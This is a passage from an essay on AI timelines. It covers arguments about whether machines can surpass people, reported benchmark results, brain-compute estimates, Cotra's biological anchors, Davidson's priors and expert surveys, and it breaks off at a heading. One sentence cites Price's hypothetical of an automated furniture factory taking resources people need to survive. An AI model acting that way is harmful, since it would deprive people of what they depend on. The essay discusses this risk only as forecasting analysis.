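Another argument of this kind is that nobody can model a brain. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, accept that the mind is entirely physical and that a computer could simulate a brain given the right equations and starting conditions. But that would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information, and nobody can measure that.

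They think learning from data fails too, because human behaviour is non-ergodic, meaning that what happens over time along one history need not match the average across many possible histories. They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, since $(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05$. But a single player who keeps playing will almost certainly lose about 5% a round over the long run, since $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.95$. The world a learning system operates in may come to differ from the one that supplied its training data, so good past performance doesn't guarantee good future performance.

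The point about particles is a serious objection to copying a brain exactly, and it weakens the argument from emulation if emulation needs that much detail. It is much less damaging to AI in general. Responding to a book by Landgrebe and Smith, Rapaport (2023) says in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they show only a practical impossibility with today's mathematics. A machine doesn't need a perfect model of a brain, or of the world, to act well. For example, a self-driving car only has to crash less often than human drivers do.

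People also have to learn from a past that never quite repeats, and they manage to, so a changing world can't be enough to rule out general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that people cope by some means no machine could share. They also argue that an exact simulation of a brain would only reproduce one history of an unpredictable system, but a person's life is also one such history.

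Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that large language models are the wrong path to human-level intelligence because they lack a model of how the world works and cannot reason properly about cause and effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that he has proposed a different architecture to supply what is missing. He is often quoted as if he belonged with these sceptics, but his objection is a reason to doubt that machines will surpass us soon, not that they ever could. A stronger version holds that current systems also cannot invent the architecture that would replace them, so progress would have to wait for human insight.

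### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Price's test treats intelligence and control of the environment as much the same thing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the two. They use "power" for the ability to change one's environment and argue that a more capable system need not have more of it. For example, a chess program that beats every human player has no power outside the game. Human control of the environment has also grown while the brain stayed much the same, which supports their distinction.

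Price and Good expect superior planning and invention to bring control. People now have so much control because of knowledge they had to discover and tools they had to invent. A system that invented faster would accumulate both faster, especially if its copies pooled what they learned.

Chalmers leaves open how closely skill at programming is linked to other abilities. A system might improve rapidly at programming without getting much better at science, war or making peace. But he notes that even a weak link could be enough for machines to surpass us, because a system that was poor at some task might be very good at designing another system to do it.

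Power also depends on access. A system needs money, equipment and permission to act, and other people and machines may compete with it or obstruct it. Sarma and colleagues say that gaining access could take decades even for very capable systems, because regulators have to approve them, companies have to reorganise, and somebody has to build the robots and factories. But people have strong reasons to grant access to a system that makes better decisions than they do, since a company that lets it run the warehouse may outcompete one that doesn't.

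The distinction therefore does not rule out superhuman intelligence. It does weaken the inference that more intelligent machines would be in control, because that depends on what people let machines do and how quickly. A system also does not need superhuman intelligence in every field to be dangerous. Price's example was an automated furniture factory that takes over resources people need to survive, which it could do without being good at philosophy.

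### What machines could do by late 2026

In mathematics, the claim that no machine could do a given task has become hard to defend. When Epoch AI published FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem in the set that no AI had solved. Few mathematicians, if any, could do as well across so many specialities.

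The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43. FrontierMath's independence has also been disputed. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded it and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and that the mathematicians who wrote them did not know this at first. That dispute predates Tier 4, so it is not evidence of a problem with the new score. Finding the answer to a problem is only part of mathematics, and someone still has to decide which problems are worth solving.

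ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to what Landgrebe and Smith think machines lack. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules, so it has to work them out by acting. People can solve all of the environments. The best AI score was 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two results for Astra from the same day in September:

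| Software around the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness, the same for every company's models | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter harness, with OpenAI's own tools for managing context | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The Foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and by that measure Astra was still well short of people. The higher figure shows how much a score can depend on the harness, not that the model improved. The Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

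Landgrebe and Smith distrust benchmarks in general, and they have some reason to. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, which would make scores too low. OpenAI also found that models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which would inflate their scores. Memory probably doesn't explain success on ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to discover the rules for itself. But its environments have fixed rules, so even a perfect score wouldn't refute a claim about the open-ended world.

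The gap is clearer on longer tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but those papers' authors rejected both results.

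All of these tests take place on a computer. Machines are still well behind people at physical work in unfamiliar places, such as rewiring an old house. This unevenness makes the distance to AGI hard to judge. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system better than people in 80% of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

### How much probability is left for "never"

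Machines might fail to surpass people this century because it is impossible, because it is too hard to finish by 2100, or because something stops the work. The arguments from Gödel, Dreyfus and Searle concern only impossibility, and none of them establishes a limit on what machines can do. It could still be impossible if brains rely on something nobody has identified and no engineer could use. Chalmers saw little evidence that they do, even though he has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is not physical. A probability of a few per cent seems reasonable for this, and anyone proposing a much larger figure would need to answer Price's second reply.

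The chance that machines won't surpass us this century is considerably higher than the chance that they never can. LeCun may be right about language models, and a replacement may take many decades to find. Wars, shortages or a lasting ban could also stop the work. Someone might give 3% to impossibility, 12% to difficulty and 10% to interruption, for a total of 25%. These numbers are judgements, and a total anywhere from 10% to 30% looks defensible for intellectual work. It should be higher for a milestone such as HLMI, which includes every physical task.

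It would be difficult now to justify a probability above one half that machines will never surpass us. In 2010, Chalmers already put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at more than a half, even though he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The probability that machines never surpass us also includes the chance of a deliberate ban, which differs from the other possibilities because it depends on people deciding to impose one.

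## Can the date be estimated from the brain's computing power or from past research?

The case for expecting machines to surpass people this century doesn't specify a decade. Forecasters can try to narrow down the date without surveying anyone. Some estimate when computers will have enough power to match a brain, and others look at how often ambitious research projects succeed in a given year.

### How much computing does a brain do?

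Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because programmers could already write software that did similar work, such as detecting edges and movement. He estimated the computing power this software would need to match a retina, then multiplied by the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated about $10^{13}$ calculations a second for the whole brain. In a 1997 essay he raised this to about $10^{14}$ and predicted that cheap machines would reach it in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used $10^{16}$ in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and expected machines to reach the human level by 2029.

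*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four ways of making the estimate and draws on consultations with more than 30 experts. It measures computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. Its main method counts the signals that synapses handle. A brain has roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and each handles an impulse between once every ten seconds and twice a second. If imitating each impulse takes 1 to 100 FLOP, matching the brain takes about $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP a second. Carlsmith gave less weight to scaling up from the retina, since the rest of the brain may work differently.

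He concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP a second was more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than $10^{21}$. These are estimates of what would be enough, so a more efficient design might need far less. A machine with too little memory or slow data transfer might still fail, even with much more computing power.

Moravec's hardware forecast was roughly right. In 2020 the V100, a chip for AI work, did about $10^{14}$ FLOP a second and cost about $10,000. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku did $4 \times 10^{17}$, above the top of Carlsmith's main range. Neither came near human ability, because nobody had the right software. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that hardware was not enough, but Moravec thought computing power determined how fast AI advanced.

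Machine learning lets forecasters roughly estimate the computation needed to produce the software, because developers obtain it by training a network, which means running it many times. ResNet-152, a program that classifies images, needs about $10^{10}$ FLOP to label one picture, but its training took about $10^{19}$, a billion times as much. To estimate a date, a forecaster therefore needs the total FLOP of a training run as well as the FLOP per second of the finished system.

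### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra built a forecast on that total in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which roughly means AI that could raise the world economy's growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also published Carlsmith's estimate and has since been renamed Coefficient Giving.

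Her method has five steps:

1. Choose a biological quantity as an anchor.
2. Convert it into the FLOP needed to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020.
3. Lower that requirement over time as algorithms improve.
4. Project how much computing developers can buy, given their spending and the price of hardware.
5. Read off the probability that they can afford enough by each year.

Nobody knows which anchor is right, so she used six and gave each a probability.

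| Anchor | What sets the training requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does from birth to about 32 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, tasks lasting months or years | 15% |
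| Evolution | The computing done by all animal brains since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor implies | 10% |

The horizon is, roughly, how much experience the system needs before it can tell whether it did well. A program that predicts the next word finds out at once, whereas one that runs a company may have to wait a year. For the brain-sized networks, Cotra calculated

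$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times D,$$

where $F$ is the FLOP the network uses per second of experience, $H$ is the horizon in seconds and $D$ is the number of examples it needs. She set $F$ at about $10^{16}$, ten times her central figure for the brain, to allow for cruder engineering. Existing networks suggested that one of this size would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $D$ grows with the number of parameters.

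Suppose for simplicity that the network needs one example per parameter. With a horizon of one second, training takes $10^{16} \times 1 \times 3 \times 10^{14} = 3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. With a horizon of a year, or about $3 \times 10^7$ seconds, it takes about $10^{38}$. The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She used a more careful rule for $D$, and her medians ran from about $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$.

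For the evolution anchor, she assumed a typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm. She assumed $10^{21}$ such creatures were alive at any time, each doing $10^4$ FLOP a second, for about $10^{16}$ seconds. Multiplying these numbers gives $10^{41}$ FLOP.

The genome anchor is based on the size of human DNA, which would fit into about 750 megabytes. If that is enough information to specify a brain, a network might need only 750 million parameters. Cotra doubted that researchers could find such a compact design, and noted that a mouse's genome is about as long as a person's. If the genome were the right guide, about $2 million should have been enough to build a system that learns a new video game within minutes, but nobody had built one despite various attempts.

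She then reduced the probability of very low requirements. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, with about $10^{23}$ FLOP for about $1 million. If that were enough for transformative AI, some company would surely have built it already. She therefore ruled out requirements below $10^{23}$ FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to $10^{27}$ FLOP, with smaller reductions for higher requirements. She also assumed that if the requirement exceeded the evolution anchor, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

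In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the resulting forecast gives a 10% chance by 2031. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, reports an earlier forecast of roughly 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. By August 2022, when she wrote the update, she had moved her median to about 2040.

### The input that mattered most

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, traces most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on it as directly as on a fixed test.

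According to Alexander, Cotra assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, but the actual rate has been about 200%, a tripling each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months. One reason for the difference is that AlexNet's task had become easy, and researchers had already made the obvious savings there, while plenty remained to be made on the hardest tasks. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other main components.

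The effect on the date is large. Alexander quotes figures from Epoch AI under which developers' computing grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so the effective computing in a training run grows 10.7-fold a year. If algorithms became only 1.3 times as efficient each year, it would grow 4.7-fold. If the requirement is a trillion times the current level, developers would reach it in just under 12 years at the faster rate and in 18 at the slower one.

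Alexander says that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the model's forecast, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* replies that estimating the computing needed for AGI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. A thousandfold error in that estimate would move the date by about three years if computing grows 10.7-fold a year, and by much more if spending stalls.

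Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also argued that Cotra's forecast was too confident because it used single values, even if sensible ones, for how fast hardware prices fell and algorithms improved. A range for algorithmic progress would have put more probability on early dates.

2050 could still be the right median for the event Cotra defined. For the world economy to grow 30% a year, companies, factories and laws would have to change as well as software, so someone could expect AGI in the 2030s but that kind of growth only around 2050.

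### Past the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. Thirty years is about $9.5 \times 10^8$ seconds, so by the age of 30 a brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOP a second has done

$$10^{15} \times 9.5 \times 10^8 \approx 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Developers have trained models with far more computation than this. Epoch AI's estimates imply that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or 20 human lifetimes. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$, or 500 lifetimes, and Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run. Many of these figures are rough because companies seldom publish them. Epoch AI labels its estimate of $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

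Computing on this scale has also become routine. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated in December 2025 that one site could do that many in a month, which is more than a dozen human lifetimes of brain computation a day.

Yet no system has reached HLMI. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. A lifetime's worth of computing is evidently not enough with the training methods developers have used so far.

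Carlsmith's estimate of the brain could still be right. A machine might need only $10^{15}$ FLOP a second to run at the human level, even though training it with today's methods takes far more computing than a brain does in a lifetime, partly because a network starts without a child's evolved brain. The estimate is also uncertain enough to change the comparison. If the true figure is $10^{17}$ FLOP a second, a lifetime comes to about $10^{26}$ FLOP, and Grok 4's training used only about five times that.

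HLMI also may not need vastly more computing power, since what is missing might be better algorithms or the right kind of experience. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that reviewers did not judge Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some people attribute this to weaker algorithms.

Cotra did not expect $10^{24}$ FLOP to be enough. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had already trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. She therefore set the median for the lifetime anchor a thousand times higher, at about $10^{27}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

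Algorithms have improved since then, so Grok 4's training compute must be adjusted before it is compared with that figure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual measure, effective compute, which is the FLOP a developer uses multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency tripled each year from 2020 to 2025, it rose 243-fold, and Grok 4's training was worth about $1.2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in 2020 terms. This is more than a hundred times the median for the lifetime anchor, so the hypothesis looks even less likely than the 5% she gave it.

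The same figure is within a factor of a hundred of $10^{31}$, the low end of her medians for brain-sized networks. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the largest runs would reach $10^{31}$ about two years after Grok 4, around 2027. That would allow a similar test of the short-horizon anchor, which had four times the weight.

### Is biology a guide to engineering?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the anchors because he expected a new approach to AI to make calculations about existing methods irrelevant. People learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, and measuring how much energy a bird uses would not have revealed the date. Alexander replies that no such break has happened so far, since most progress has come from more computing and steadily better algorithms. Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would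 probably find something better before then. That is a good reason to expect an earlier date than Cotra's, though we can't tell from it how much earlier.

The evolution anchor is the weakest as a prediction. If evolution ran at $10^{25}$ FLOP a second, AlphaStar's training run equals about a hundredth of a second of evolution. By that standard, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first tiny animals with neurons, but it could beat professional players at a complicated game. Natural selection was also wasteful, because population sizes depended on the food supply and many well-adapted animals died by accident.

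On the other hand, $10^{41}$ FLOP covers only what nervous systems computed, without simulating the animals' environment. One participant in an online discussion, *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, suggested allowing one graphics card for each of 10 billion human-sized creatures. At $5 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP a second per card, this would add about one and a half times as much computation as the brains. The same commenter thought that shortcuts might reduce the computation a millionfold.

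Comparisons between other machines and their natural counterparts give only rough guidance. Cotra cites a brief investigation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who found that human products typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural equivalents, and 10 to 1,000 times as much to run. Even if AI fits this pattern, each range spans a factor of 100.

In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but thinks the anchors can still set limits on the date. Even the evolution anchor is useful for this. If $10^{41}$ FLOP would almost certainly be enough, someone who says that AI is centuries away has to explain why developers won't be able to afford that much computation or an efficient substitute.

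### A forecast from the record of research

A forecaster can also ignore the brain and consider only how long people have been trying to build intelligent machines. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (March 2021), Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Each year this person learns how much effort went into AI research and that nobody has built AGI, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

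Suppose that the chance of success is the same every year but unknown. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule starts by treating all values of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 64 years of failure, from 1956 to 2020, it gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to the end of 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Nobody should have been that confident about so ambitious a project. The results also depend on the unit of time, since counting months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%.

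Davidson avoids both problems by choosing the first year's chance, $p$, separately. One way to picture this is to imagine $1/p$ attempts before 1956, of which exactly one succeeded. Every real year of failure adds an attempt but no success. After $m$ years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1/p + m}.$$

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Let the initial probability density of $q$ be proportional to $(1-q)^{1/p-2}$, so that the average of $q$ is $p$. Seeing $m$ failures multiplies the density by $(1-q)^m$, and the average of $q$ becomes $1/(1/p+m)$. When $p = 1/2$, the initial density is flat and the result is Laplace's rule.

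This is a hazard rate, the chance that something happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. To get the chance over $k$ years, multiply together the chances of failing in each of them. Almost everything cancels:

$$\frac{1/p+m-1}{1/p+m} \times \frac{1/p+m}{1/p+m+1} \times \cdots \times \frac{1/p+m+k-2}{1/p+m+k-1} = \frac{1/p+m-1}{1/p+m+k-1}.$$

Subtracting from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

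$$\frac{k}{1/p+m+k-1}.$$

With $p = 1/300$, $m = 64$ and $k = 16$, this is $16/379$, or about 4%.

The table gives the chance of AGI from 2021 to 2036. That chance depends far more on $p$ than on the starting date, unless $p$ is large. Davidson's later starting date, 2000, is roughly when a computer as powerful as a brain first became affordable.

| First-year chance | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
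|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 11.9% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 19.8% | 43.2% |

Someone in 1956 who put the first-year chance at 1/300 would have given even odds of success within 299 years. Davidson favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100 after considering other technologies, such as ambitious but feasible ones that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He acknowledged that this choice was highly subjective.

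So 64 years of failure are weak evidence that AGI is far away. With $p = 1/300$, they lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Under this rule, someone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 would mostly be relying on a starting belief that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Counting calendar years also treats 1960 and 2020 alike, although far more people worked on AI in 2020. Davidson therefore tried counting percentage increases in total research effort, or in the computing used for the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many more "attempts". His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when he counted research effort, and to 15% when he counted computing. Combining these approaches, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, gave him about 8% by 2036, with a plausible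 range of 1% to 18%. For 2100 his central estimate was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" in AI research, let alone give it a probability. Research is cumulative, and a year's work in 1956 had no real chance of producing AGI. Davidson replied to this kind of objection by modelling AGI as a series of steps that researchers had to complete in order. The yearly chance of AGI in this model was at first much lower than in the simpler model, but came within a factor of two of it within a few decades.

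The more serious limitation is that the rule ignores visible progress. If 2026 ends without AGI, six more years will count as failures, and with $p = 1/300$ the estimated chance of AGI in the following year will have fallen from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. In those six years AI systems went from writing passable paragraphs to solving research-level mathematics. In 2021 Davidson thought that leaving out such evidence made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI, but the omission now probably makes them too low.

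He meant the result as a starting point to combine with other evidence. Suppose the progress since 2020 is ten times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as it is otherwise. A probability of 8% is odds of 0.087 to 1, and multiplying by ten gives 0.87 to 1, or about 47%. The factor of ten is invented, and most of the disagreement would be about its size, which the prior doesn't help determine.

### What forecasters still use in 2026

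Later models have kept most of Cotra's framework but replaced her anchors. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* also combines investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, but estimates the computing requirement from how language models improve with scale. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based the requirement for an automated programmer on the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, according to its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026).

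In 2023 Davidson also published a version of Cotra's computing-based model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the median came out at 2030. Sarma and colleagues say that models of this type now centre on the 2030s, but that the influential ones lack independent validation. The 13-year shift from updating the inputs is a good reason to seek that validation.

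Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research and development by the end of the year, according to a summary of her post from Planned Obsolescence. By March, she had concluded from METR's measurements that her January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

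## What dates do researchers and forecasting panels give?

Every model of AI timelines contains numbers that its author chose by judgment, such as the weights Cotra gave her anchors. Other forecasters ask people directly for a date. Some ask AI researchers, who know the technology. Others ask people with a good record of predicting world events, since knowing a technology doesn't make someone good at predicting when it will advance.

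Forecasts differ widely. AI researchers surveyed at the end of 2024 collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. In spring 2026, the median member of an expert panel expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. As of July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a general AI system in 2032.

### Researchers' dates since 2012

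The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom defined the term as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, which is an easier test than the one AI Impacts later used under the same name.

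AI Impacts has since run four surveys with nearly identical questions. The table gives the year by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance of each milestone.

| Survey | Answers collected | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | 2040–2050 (easier definition) | – |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| AI Impacts | June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
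| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for 2016 to 2023 are those that Grace and colleagues give. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, had first reported 2059 for the 2022 survey. The latest dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the most recent paper, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. (AI Impacts' website calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own survey a year earlier had 2,778 respondents.)

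That paper came out in September 2026, but its respondents answered 21 months earlier, before Epoch AI had published FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that an AI system has since solved. Their date of 2042 therefore reflects what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

The HLMI date moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 18 years closer in about two and a half years. Grace and colleagues checked whether the jump between 2022 and 2023 could be due to chance differences in who replied, and found that very unlikely. They note that ChatGPT came out between those two surveys and that governments began to discuss regulating AI.

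The same researchers hardly changed their forecasts for particular abilities. Both surveys included the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. From 2022 to 2023, the dates moved earlier for 21 of these tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year, while the date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. Compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Researchers had come to expect HLMI sooner but many individual tasks later, which is hard to explain if they based their HLMI forecasts on their forecasts for the tasks.

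Grace and colleagues also made an indirect estimate by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Someone who thinks their area has come a third of the way in ten years would, at the same pace, expect it to take another twenty. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly about HLMI. The projection may be too long because it assumes a steady pace, whereas 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said the first. But it may also be too short as an estimate for HLMI, because reaching human level in one area is much easier than doing every task.

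### How thousands of answers become one year

AI Impacts gets each date from the gamma curves that it fits to respondents' three points. If $t$ is the number of years since the survey, the curve for respondent $i$ is

$$F_i(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k_i)} \int_0^{t/\theta_i} x^{k_i-1} e^{-x}\, dx,$$

where $k_i$ controls the shape of the curve and $\theta_i$ stretches it over time. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually cannot pass exactly through all three points, so AI Impacts takes a close fit. It then averages the curves of all $n$ respondents:

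$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t).$$

The published date is the year in which $\bar{F}$ reaches 0.5.

This date comes from averaging the respondents' probability curves, so it can differ from the date the median respondent gives. Suppose one researcher in five thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within four years, while the other four give it practically none. The average curve reaches 10% after four years, although nobody in the group gives that figure. A minority who expected HLMI very soon may similarly account for much of the 2023 result of a 10% chance by 2027. Averaging curves does limit the effect of extreme answers. A respondent who expects HLMI in 3,000 years has almost the same effect on the figure for 2047 as one who expects it in 300, whereas either could badly distort an average of the years themselves.

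Other summaries of the same survey can give different dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers in 2016 for full automation of labour were a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. The 50% date is therefore 2116, twenty years earlier than the averaged curves give. In December 2024, AI Impacts published Ben Weinstein-Raun's reanalysis of the 2023 data, together with the code, so that others can try different methods on the same answers.

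The wording of the question matters as much as the method. In 2023, respondents who were asked to name years gave HLMI even odds of arriving within 17 years, by about 2040, while those who were asked for probabilities by fixed years gave it even odds within 34 years, by about 2057. AI Impacts had assigned the two versions at random, so the groups should have held much the same views. Someone with a definite probability curve in mind would have given the same curve either way, so most respondents presumably made one up on the spot.

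Nobody has established why people give earlier dates when asked for a year than when asked for a probability. Someone asked for the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving may start by imagining that it arrives, while someone asked how likely it is within twenty years may start by thinking of what might delay it. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers, and there is no special reason to think that the truth lies between them.

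The 17-year gap between the two versions is nearly as large as the shift from 2061 to 2042 over eight years. The gap doesn't explain the shift, because AI Impacts used both versions each time. Even the later of the two dates from 2023 came before the combined date from 2022. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers have changed their minds than of the right date.

### Every task, but not every job?

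Since jobs are made up of tasks, full automation of labour can't come later than HLMI. For any year $t$, a consistent forecaster must have

$$\Pr(\text{FAOL by } t) \geq \Pr(\text{HLMI by } t).$$

The researchers' answers go the other way every time, by 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

This can happen without any respondent being inconsistent, because AI Impacts asked different people about the two milestones. In 2023, 1,714 respondents gave dates for HLMI and 774 gave dates for full automation. But AI Impacts assigned respondents to the questions at random, so the inconsistency lies in how researchers as a group react to the two questions.

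Grace and colleagues point out that respondents were prepared differently for the two questions. Before dating full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a hard case in mind, perhaps a priest or a nurse, when they reached the main question. Nobody asked the HLMI group to look for the hardest task, and its members could easily take "every task" to mean "the sort of thing AI does".

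Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The others could allow for wars and collapses. This could explain some of the 69-year delay, but it could explain most of it only if respondents thought a lasting catastrophe very likely.

Taken at face value, the answers imply that people will have AI that does everything better than they do and then not make full use of it for several generations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, questions whether researchers really expect this. On his reading of the results, AI would also be doing the AI research for two of those generations. He suspects that respondents chose not to think very hard about it, and the large effect of question wording on their answers supports him.

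A reader who wants one date from the 2023 survey could treat its two questions as measuring the same event and average the answers equally. The HLMI curve reached 50% in 2047. The curve for full automation reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, so in 2047 it was between those values. The average for 2047 is therefore between 30% and 50%, which puts the combined date for even odds later than 2047. Quoting only the HLMI date means choosing the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question.

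Neither milestone is superintelligence. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median researcher gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. Another group of 299 respondents judged an argument much like Good's, that AI systems doing nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. Of these, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly right, 24% gave it about even odds and 47% thought it unlikely.

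### The researchers who did not reply

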